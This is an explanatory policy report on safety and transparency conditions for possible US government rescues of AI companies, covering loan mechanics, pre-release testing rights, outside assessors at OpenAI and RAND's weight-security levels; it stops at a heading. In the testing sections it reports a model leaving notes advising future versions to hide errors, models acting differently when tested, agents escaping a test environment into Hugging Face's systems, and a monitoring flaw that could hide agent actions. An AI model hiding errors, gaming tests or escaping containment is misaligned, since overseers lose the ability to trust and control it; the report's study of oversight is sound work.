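# Safety and Transparency Conditions for Government Rescues of AI Companies

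## What a rescue condition is, and what repayment changes

A government rescues a company when it gives public money or public credit to a firm that cannot otherwise meet its obligations. The United States did so repeatedly in 2008, for banks, an insurer and carmakers. Since November 2025, American politicians, researchers and executives have argued about whether it should ever rescue an AI developer. Most of the argument concerns the money, but the government could also ask the developer for safer and more open conduct in return, such as letting outsiders test a model before release, guarding it against theft and reporting accidents. The rescue agreement is the contract that sets the terms of the aid, and a condition is a duty that the firm accepts in that agreement in exchange for the aid.

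Rescues take four main forms. In a loan, the government lends the firm money, often in instalments. In a guarantee, a private bank lends the money and the government promises to pay only if the firm defaults. The bank charges less interest because it bears the government's risk instead of the firm's. In a share purchase, the government buys part of the firm, which has no debt to repay, and the government can end its involvement by selling the shares. In a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a set quantity of what the firm makes, such as computing time or the use of its models for an AI developer, and the firm can borrow against that promise. In his draft of a House resolution against all such aid, Representative Greg Casar (2026) names emergency lending by the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), direct capital infusions and debt guarantees. He also cites precedents from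 2008, when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation guaranteed bank debt and the Treasury committed capital to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

Some writers define bailouts much more broadly. The legal scholar Cheryl Block divided them into overt ones, such as stock purchases and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as relief from taxes or other legal obligations. Matthew Scherer uses the same division in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report from the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank. In the AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, researchers critical of the industry argue that a bailout has already started. They cite federal tax credits for data centers, direct investment in AI companies, and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is meant to power Microsoft's data centers. Those are subsidies,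 and nobody claims that Microsoft could not pay its bills. In the narrower sense, no federal rescue of an AI developer appears to have happened as of early December 2026. The lawmakers who want to rule one out describe it as a future event.

### Conditions, regulations, procurement terms and pledges

A regulation binds every firm within its scope, with or without the firm's consent. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter for AI companies would work this way. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress itself would have to license every AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and developers could not release high-risk systems until a federal authority had cleared them. A rescue agreement could contain the same clearance requirement. It would bind only the firm that signed it, and Congress would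 not have to pass an AI law first (Jayapal's framework is not yet a bill). Unlike a contract, however, a law stays in force until it is repealed.

A procurement term governs what the government buys. An agency that licenses a chatbot can require that its own copy keep records of every query, but the term ordinarily doesn't apply to the model the firm sells to everybody else. When a rescue takes the form of a purchase commitment, the government is both customer and rescuer, so the drafters would have to specify whether a duty applies to the product or the company.

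Voluntary pledges are the least binding of these arrangements. In the autumn of 2026, technology executives met at the White House to sign an accord that Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* calls "self-policing." A company that breaks such a pledge loses some reputation, but if it breaks a rescue condition, the government can try to take something away because the company accepted public money in exchange for its promise.

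### The six parts of a condition

A condition needs six parts before anyone can enforce it. Suppose the government wants outsiders to examine a developer's new model before release.

1. The duty is what the firm must do or must not do. "Give outside testers access to each new model" is a duty. "Develop AI responsibly" is not, because nobody could prove a breach.
2. The trigger is the event that brings the duty into force. If the trigger is "release", the agreement has to say whether a preview for fifty customers counts, or the firm will decide that for itself.
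3. The checker is the person or body that judges whether the firm complied: an agency, an outside auditor, or (the weakest choice) the firm.
4. The evidence is what the checker gets to see. Testers who receive the model and testers who receive a slide deck about the model can both sign the same form.
5. The remedy is what follows a breach, such as a missed instalment, a penalty or a court order.
6. The end date is the day or event on which the duty lapses. Loan agreements commonly tie a borrower's duties to the period in which it owes money, so a drafter who leaves this part blank has probably chosen repayment.

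Published proposals tend to fill two or three of the six. Andrew Leahey, a law professor at Drexel University, argued in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025) that AI companies with federal support should accept clawbacks, which would let the government recover its money if the promised jobs do not appear. That gives a duty and a remedy, but not who counts the jobs, from which records, or by what date. He would also make companies publish impact assessments before they start building. That requirement has a duty, a clear trigger and public evidence, but no remedy. A newspaper column has no room for more, but a rescue agreement would have to fill in the rest, and officials would have to negotiate those terms with the firm's lawyers.

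### The example firm

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A model loses that status when enough stronger ones appear, so a five-year agreement has to specify who decides which models count.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, which the developer stores as computer files. Anyone who copies these files can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards.

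The example firm is fictional, and its figures serve only to show how each condition would apply. It develops AI models, has revenue of $20 billion a year, and has one frontier model that it has not yet released. When it can no longer meet its obligations, it takes a five-year federal loan of $30 billion. After 24 months it refinances, borrowing from private lenders to repay the government in full. In year four another company buys it.

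The example firm's size is plausible, if a little modest. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026). The example firm earns roughly three-fifths as much, and its loan equals a year and a half of its revenue.

### What repayment changes

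A lender can threaten a borrower in two ways. It can withhold the next payment it was due to make to the borrower, and it can call in the loan, which means demanding the whole balance at once because the borrower broke a term. Once the borrower has repaid the debt, the lender can no longer do either.

The first can run out well before that. If the government pays the example firm its $30 billion in instalments over the first year, then from month 12 it has nothing left to withhold, although the firm still owes everything. (Slower instalments would keep the threat alive for longer, but a firm on the edge of default usually needs the cash early.)

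The threat to call in the loan is least believable when repayment would hurt the firm most. In the early months, the example firm cannot find $30 billion, so the demand would push it into bankruptcy, which the government lent the money to prevent. The firm's managers know this and may doubt that any official would do it over a late test report. As the firm recovers, the threat becomes easier to believe but hurts less, because a healthy firm can borrow from a bank and lose only the difference in interest. If private lenders charge three percentage points more than the government, the difference on $30 billion is $900 million a year, or $2.7 billion over the 36 months that remain after month 24, leaving fees aside.

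By the same calculation, the firm saves money by repaying early if the conditions cost it more than $900 million a year, in delayed sales or in staff and computing time. Heavy conditions on a cheap loan can therefore lead the firm to repay early, which ends the conditions. If the government charges more than the market does, as a penalty for needing help, the firm will repay as soon as a bank will lend to it, whatever the conditions cost.

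In the example, the government planned for 60 months of influence and got 24. Suppose the firm's agreement requires outside testing before release but doesn't say whether that requirement survives repayment. A frontier model released in month 20 must be tested, but one released in month 26 may not have to be, and the firm chooses both the release date and the repayment date. Waiting does not make the model safer, and refinancing does not make its weights harder to steal. The banks that now hold the debt care about their interest and have little reason to put the government's safety terms in their own contract, and the buyer who arrives in year four never negotiated with the government.

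Under the other forms of rescue, the government's influence declines differently. A guarantor has most of its influence before it signs, since it cannot easily withdraw a promise a bank has already relied on, and the rest ends when the firm repays the bank. A shareholder keeps its votes until it sells its shares. A customer with a purchase commitment keeps some influence until the last order. An agreement can also state that certain duties survive repayment, and some legal forms outlast a loan, but those duties then need a means of enforcement other than the loan.

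### The bailout debate of 2025 and 2026

The current argument over government rescues of AI companies began at a *Wall Street Journal* conference in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, spoke in favor of a government "backstop" for the company's spending on chips and data centers. According to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*, she said it would lower the cost of financing and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's price that a company can cover with debt. When the interviewer asked if she meant a federal backstop, she answered "Exactly." Late that day she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word had "muddied the point".

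Friar was describing a guarantee for a company that was still paying its bills, which would have become a rescue only if OpenAI stopped paying. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that, two days later, officials said the administration was not considering the idea and had no plans to. They spoke anonymously, and such a statement would not bind anyone a year later. Within weeks, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, posted that AI investment made up half of economic growth and that a reversal would risk recession. Open Markets Institute counts his post among the industry's early hints that it may want help.

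Casar and Representative Maxine Waters unveiled their resolution on October 28, 2026, the week before the midterm elections, and introduced it the next day with eleven other House Democrats, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). They oppose any rescue of insolvent AI firms, or of financial firms with exposure to AI, and want such companies to go through ordinary insolvency procedures. For an AI developer, that means bankruptcy. A company can use Chapter 11 to restructure its debts while it keeps operating, or Chapter 7 to sell its assets and pay its creditors, as Luckey explains in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (2026).

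The resolution is nonbinding, and Luckey notes that it would leave existing laws on federal assistance intact. Even if the House adopted it, the Federal Reserve would keep its emergency lending powers. Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress, and he may well get one because Democrats won both chambers in November. They took at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Pending measures lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the resolution in January.

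Senator Adam Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, said on November 19 that no AI company is too big to fail and that there will be no taxpayer-funded bailout. Four days later, Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) relayed a report by the news site Semafor that he planned to introduce a resolution when Congress returned and would be the first senator to do so. A search of the news up to December 3 found no report that he had introduced it.

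In the Open Markets Institute report, Scherer makes the fullest case against any rescue. He argues that the AI industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, that technology companies are not like banks, whose failure spreads to other firms, and that the government could address any harm from a crash with other policies. He also raises the general objection that bailouts reduce public confidence in democratic institutions and encourage the excessive risk-taking that leads to the next crisis. *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), from the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, called on Democrats to refuse public funds "under any circumstance". Some conservatives share the concern about risk-taking. Townhall's commentator supports the House Democrats, arguing that investors examine valuations more carefully when they expect no rescue,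 and worries that a government shareholding, such as the 5 percent that OpenAI's chief executive has offered, would lead investors to expect a rescue again.

Opponents of a rescue disagree about how bad a crash would be. Scherer expects no contagion comparable to a banking crisis. Casar, in his draft, warns of consequences "similar if not more significant" than those of 2008. In *After the AI Crash*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Asad Ramzanali (2026) also thinks a crash could spread to the whole economy through private credit, pension funds and the shares that AI, cloud and chip companies own in each other. If Scherer is right, a government could keep a promise of no bailouts without much harm to the economy. The promise is harder to trust if Casar and Ramzanali are right, because the government would face the same pressure its predecessor gave in to in 2008, with only a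 nonbinding resolution to hold it back.

Others would let the government help, but on terms it can enforce. Leahey writes in Bloomberg Government that industrial policy is not inherently wrong, and objects instead to support with "no enforceable strings attached". Besides clawbacks, he asks for reports on energy use, disclosure of overlapping state and local tax deals, and a share of revenue for local communities. He is writing about subsidies to a solvent industry and does not extend the argument to model safety, but it applies there fairly easily. A company that wants public money enough to disclose its tax deals would probably disclose its test results too.

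Ramzanali stands between the two positions. He writes that Congress should not bail out AI firms, related technology companies or the financial firms that a crash would hurt. But if the government gives any firm financial relief, he thinks it should obtain "commensurate public benefits", such as a public equity stake. His other demands are for laws that would apply to the whole industry. He wants Congress to separate the companies that build algorithms from those that own data centers, as the Glass-Steagall Act once separated commercial from investment banking. He would also ban business models that depend on surveillance and create a new agency to regulate digital utilities. In a downturn, he expects the large cloud companies to cut activities that bring in no revenue, including research. Safety work at a failing developer would be in the same position.

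Help may also come in a form that can't carry conditions. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that a permitting bill the Senate passed late in 2026 is a covert bailout, because it would make data centers easier to build and write the industry's preferred energy policies into law. They say much the same of a White House request that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. Calling the bill a bailout is a stretch, since it sends no money to a failing firm. Still, this kind of relief reaches a whole industry without any company signing anything, so the government gives up something of value without a contract in which it could ask for safety testing or anything else.

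An overt rescue, if one comes, will probably come fast. In 2008 the government rescued Bear Stearns, then Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, then the insurer AIG, and then Wall Street as a whole. The Open Markets Institute report criticizes the government for giving out the money on terms very favorable to the companies, with little opportunity for public input. Ramzanali wants lawmakers to debate their response before a crash because, in a rush, they shelve whatever takes time to work out. Officials who have only a weekend to write a rescue agreement will use clauses that are already drafted.

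## Testing of models before release

In pre-deployment testing, outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it or uses it internally. Officials drafting a rescue agreement would find more existing practice to draw on here than for most other conditions. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to let the US government test their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Those commitments were voluntary, but a rescue agreement could make testing mandatory. Its drafters would have to specify which rights the government gets, because "testing" can mean several different ones.

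### The rights to test, to publish and to stop a release

A rescue agreement can give outsiders the right to test a model and, separately, the right to publish what they find. It can also let someone, usually an official, block the release until the firm has fixed a problem. If the agreement grants only the right to test, the firm still decides whether to publish the findings and whether to release the model.

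The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards and its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final version to check this, but OpenAI launched the model anyway, as it was entitled to do.

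The example firm could do the same after a worse finding, such as a report from the testers in month 10 that its new model would give serious help to criminals. If the testers have only a right to test, the firm can launch the model the following week without breaching anything.

Publication would make that harder, because customers, lenders and members of Congress could read the report too. But developers often control what testers publish. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of the page, though readers are usually told less. Government testers may be no more open. The US testing center has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August, according to the Associated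 Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

A right to stop a release is the strongest of the three and the easiest to abuse. An official could block a model because its developer had annoyed the president. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave a similar warning about a weaker power, the government's role in choosing which companies get early access to new models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes him as saying this role could "open the door to potential weaponization". The risk is greater with a veto, so a rescue agreement should list the dangers that justify blocking a release.

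### What each level of access lets testers find

Testers with ordinary access use the model as a customer would, with every safeguard running. They can learn whether the product refuses dangerous requests and how hard the refusals are to get around. But when the model fails to produce something dangerous, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or a safeguard stopped it. The difference matters because users may get past the safeguards after release, and a thief who copies the model weights can remove the safeguards.

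Testers who receive a model with its safeguards switched off can measure the model's own abilities and tendencies. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final model and a "railfree" version without safeguards. Suppose testers run the example firm's new model without safeguards in a simulated computer network, and in 30 percent of runs it attacks targets outside its assignment, unprompted. The firm's previous model did so in 5 percent. This test wouldn't measure how many attacks the safeguards would have prevented, but it would reveal a sixfold increase in the tendency to attack, which testers might miss if they could use only the protected version.

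Testers with this kind of access also need a good harness, the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and work through long tasks. In its May 2026 guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI warns that a standardized harness can understate what a model can do, and says that the choice of harness materially changed GPT-5.5's results in cyber tests. A firm could therefore give testers the right model with an unsuitable harness and receive a falsely reassuring report.

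Testing carries its own risk because models can act beyond a test's intended boundaries. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified such incidents. Some cyber evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards, so an agreement that gives testers access to models in this state should also require them to contain the models.

With access to training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, testers can see roughly when a behavior appeared. The training records may also show whether the developer had been rewarding it by accident. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports two findings that support giving testers this access. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from the user. Earlier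 research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior in AI models, showed that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. A model that behaves well in the final test may therefore have behaved worse in training, which only the training records would show.

Staff-level access adds the firm's code, internal documents, monitoring systems and people. With it, outsiders can examine how the company supervises its models and whether it does what it claims. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot between July 21 and August 11. They found several weaknesses in its monitoring system, including one that could have hidden hundreds of actions by AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system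 in pilot review*. Questioning a chatbot would probably not have revealed that flaw. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, with OpenAI free to redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

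Even staff-level access is of little use without enough time. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers investigated, and that OpenAI gave them two days on site at first and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

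### The American arrangements of 2026

On May 5 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the center since 2024, renegotiated their own agreements.

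CAISI has no power to block a launch. Its announcement describes the agreements' purpose as "driving voluntary product improvements", and Tom's Hardware points out that the center lacks permanent legal standing. By November, it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent head. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally.

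President Trump's executive order of June 2 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) added a second voluntary channel. Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but gave dangerous advice on biology would apparently not be covered.

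The order's testing provisions also cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. A rescue agreement might still require clearance, since the firm would be consenting by contract, but officials would need authority from another law, such as the one that funded the rescue. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks harm to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. A firm asking the same government for $30 billion would feel more of that pressure than most developers.

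The administration finalized the order's framework in August but had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If a rescue agreement merely required the firm to follow an unpublished framework, the public could not check what the firm had promised.

### The outside assessors at OpenAI

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic had already made the same commitment. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. It linked these agreements to its promises under the White House accord. The newsletter thezvi describes the terms.

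Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will see relevant code, training data and checkpoints, but only for the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons, or if sharing it is technically infeasible. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

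Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

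METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful behavior. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and it has not yet agreed with OpenAI on the scope of a second assessment. Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends), and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which looks a lot like contract work, according to the newsletter. Goodfire will publish some findings.

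Critics said these arrangements fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, objected that the company has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the terms a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had asked colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access when Altman had already promised full access. The newsletter's author adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

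OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request a company statement on things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use.

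The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, because an employee can talk to colleagues without asking the company to choose them. But the terms are better than those of the summer pilot, which didn't let researchers independently disclose redactions. Apollo's right to report a refused attestation would be worth copying into a rescue agreement, since it lets the AI company protect a secret without hiding that it has done so. The larger weakness is that these pilots are short, and their published terms don't oblige OpenAI to offer the same access for its next model.

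### A draft clause

The following terms would give the government all three rights, with limits on each.

1. The firm must notify the testing body 45 days before it first gives outsiders access to a new frontier model, connects the model to its own working systems, or uses the model to build another one.
2. Within five days of the notice, the firm must hand over the version it plans to use and a version without safeguards, together with its best harness, the checkpoints and the training records. The testers choose which employees to interview.
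3. The testers have 30 days from the day the firm completes the handover. They may take another 15 days, once, if they describe in writing a serious danger and the tests they still need. They must keep the version without safeguards in a closed environment.
4. The government chooses the testers, and the firm pays their costs in advance into an account that the government controls.
5. If the testers miss the deadline, the firm may go ahead unless they have already reported a danger listed in the agreement. They may finish their work afterwards.
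6. If they report a listed danger, the firm must wait until they confirm a fix. Either side may take a dispute to a named official, who has ten days to decide and must give written reasons.
7. The testers publish their conclusions 30 days after finishing. The firm may remove trade secrets and details useful to an attacker, but no conclusions, and the testers may describe what it removed.
8. These duties end five years after signing, even if the firm repays the loan earlier.

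The handover takes five days, the tests 30 and a dispute ten, for a total of 45 days. The 30 days come from the June order. They start only when the handover is complete, since otherwise a firm could use up the testing time by delivering files slowly. The delay before publication gives the firm time to make repairs. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants its assessors to allow time for repairs.

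The agreement would also need to define "new frontier model". The NSA's classified threshold would not work well, because the firm can't be sure of obeying a rule it has not read. A list of public tests with a minimum score on each would be cruder but clearer. The agreement could use the same tests to decide when an update counts as a new model, for instance when its scores rise by more than a fixed margin.

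Testing itself would be cheap for a company of this size. A team like Apollo's, with six people working for four months at an assumed $40,000 per person per month, would cost the example firm $960,000, or about 0.005 percent of its yearly revenue. Computing time would add to that, and a delayed release could cost far more.

The rule for when testing runs late is the hardest to get right. If the firm had to wait until the testers finished, a center with a $10 million budget and no permanent head could hold up the recovery of a company the government had just rescued. But letting the firm go ahead without the results would allow officials to get a model released untested by doing nothing. The draft lets the firm go ahead, and to reduce this risk it also lets the testers finish and publish their findings after the launch. Naming a second testing body in the agreement would also help, since it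 could run the tests when the usual one has no staff free.

### A model the firm never releases

Suppose the example firm finishes its frontier model in month 10 and uses it only internally, to write software and help train a successor. If the agreement required testing only before release, this model would never have to be tested. The firm might have a sound business reason for using the model this way, since lower engineering costs would help it recover.

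A model can be dangerous before it is released. The agents that got into Hugging Face's systems were taking part in a test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), some evaluators argue that a review at the end of development misses behavior that appears during training or internal use. CAISI's evaluations of unreleased models also show that testers don't need a launch date to do their work.

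Under the draft clause, the firm must give notice before it connects the model to its working systems. A limit on the number of users would be easier to measure but worse, because forty engineers with an unsafe model can do as much damage as four thousand. The clause does not apply to closed test environments, because the firm could not develop the model without running it in training and experiments. Since the Hugging Face incident, nobody can assume that such an environment will stay closed, so the drafters should add that if the model escapes, the testing period starts at once and the firm must suspend the model's use.

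Publishing a report is more difficult when the model is secret, because competitors would learn that it exists and roughly how good it is. The firm has a fair claim to keep that confidential, and the testers could send the full report only to the government. The public then could not tell whether officials had acted on it.

### Finding an untested model after repayment

In month 24 the example firm repays the loan, and the government loses whatever access to the accounts it had as a lender. Suppose in month 30 the firm starts using another new model internally without notifying anyone. The draft clause still forbids this, but officials can't enforce it against a model they don't know about.

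The rescue conditions could require the firm to submit a signed list of the frontier models it is training or using every three months until the end of year five. A senior executive would have to sign each list. The firm could still hide a model by leaving it off, but a knowingly false statement to a federal agency can be a crime, and few executives would risk prosecution to spare their employer a month of testing.

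Computing records offer a partial check on the list. Training a frontier model takes a lot of computing capacity, and if the firm rents that capacity, the supplier has billing records. The agreement could require the firm to let its suppliers share the billing totals with the government. A large unexplained increase would justify questions, though it might only mean the firm had more customers. A firm with its own data centers would have to supply the records itself.

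Employees are probably the most likely source. Dozens of people would know about the model, and some of them would know about the clause. The agreement could let them report directly to the testing body, release them from any confidentiality duty that would prevent this, and forbid the firm from punishing them. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo, by contrast, if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, a rule that would help a firm with something to hide.

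The government might also learn of the model through a report of an incident. In October, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation, including notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are voluntary, and the government would be notified only after the model had done something it shouldn't.

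In year four, the buyer will want a list of everything it is paying for, and an unreleased frontier model would be among the most valuable items. The agreement could require the firm to send the government the same list before the sale closes, but by then the firm could have been using the untested model for a year or more.

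## Security standards for model weights

Outside testing does little good if a thief already has the model. A developer that offers a model through its own service can fix it, withdraw it or refuse a customer, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. The thief can make more copies, and nobody could prove that every copy had been deleted. The research organization RAND (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

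Theft is also far cheaper than training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights. In 2024 RAND put the running cost at under half a cent for roughly 750 words.

A firm short of cash has reasons to cut security first. Security brings in no revenue, and cutting it does no immediate visible harm. If the example firm spends $400 million a year on security (an assumed figure), halving that budget saves 1 percent of its revenue without upsetting customers. Much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, such as the victims of an attack that the stolen model helped carry out. The firm might not even notice the theft, since the most persistent attackers usually stay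 inside a system for years before anyone finds them.

Financial trouble also makes model weights easier to steal. RAND lists 38 ways to get at them, including bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. An engineer whose shares have become worthless is probably easier to bribe than one who expects to get rich. Layoffs produce former employees with grudges, whose passwords still work if the company doesn't close their accounts promptly.

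### RAND's five security levels

Most people in the field use a scale from the same RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five categories by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some measures RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
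| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tightly controlled access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
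| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The researchers asked experts to rate how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assigned each defense to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. By these ratings, eight of the 38 attacks are probably beyond attackers weaker than the state-backed groups at SL4, so a developer aiming for SL3 can ignore them.

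The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that the necessary work might take five years.

It seems reasonable to require the example firm to reach SL3 within 12 months of signing. RAND considered most of its urgent recommendations feasible in about a year, including reducing the number of copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and setting up a program against insider threats. A promise of SL5 would do more harm than good, because the firm would breach it from the first day and officials would get used to excusing the breach.

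Developers generally don't announce which level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on SL4. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), but most risk management efforts of this kind remain voluntary. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, reports that the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the top level into a standard that companies could adopt.

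RAND did not write its levels as a compliance standard, and the two sides of a contract might read "SL3" differently. Officials could cite the established government standards that RAND builds into the scale. SL3 includes the measures in NIST's Special Publication 800-171, which covers sensitive government information on contractors' systems. SL4 adds the "High" standard of FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services.

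### A list of measures or a required result

A rescue agreement could require specific security measures, such as a limit of 50 people with access to the weights. Alternatively, it could require the company's security to withstand a team of hired attackers trying to steal the weights.

A list lets an auditor count the people and lets the firm know in advance whether it complies. But a firm can meet every item and still be vulnerable. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another, and a thief needs only one route. One of its examples is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. A list also goes out of date, and the original would be five years old by the end of the example firm's agreement. RAND expected its advice on defenses specific to AI to change rapidly, and Bengio and colleagues report more evidence of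 attackers using AI in real operations.

A required result stays relevant for longer, because the hired attackers can use whatever methods are current. However, the cost of meeting it is harder to predict. As attackers improve, the firm must spend more to meet the same contract requirement, and it may well argue that it never agreed to pay for that.

A failed attack is also weak evidence that the firm's defenses work. Suppose they would let one attack in ten succeed. If the hired team makes five independent attempts, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the firm would probably pass. With 20 attempts, the chance that all fail drops to 12 percent. The agreement therefore has to specify how hard the team tries. For SL3, RAND asks for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. This access also lets the team test what a disloyal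 employee could do. However, RAND assumes that the strongest states have methods nobody else knows about, so no hired team can imitate them.

The best clause would probably combine a short list of security measures with a yearly attack by a team that the government chooses. The firm could replace a listed measure if the auditor agreed that the substitute was at least as good. If the attack succeeded, the firm would have 60 days to repair the weakness before a second attempt, and only a second success would count as a breach of the clause. If the first success counted, the firm would have a strong reason to hide its weak points from the team.

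### The parts of a CFIUS agreement

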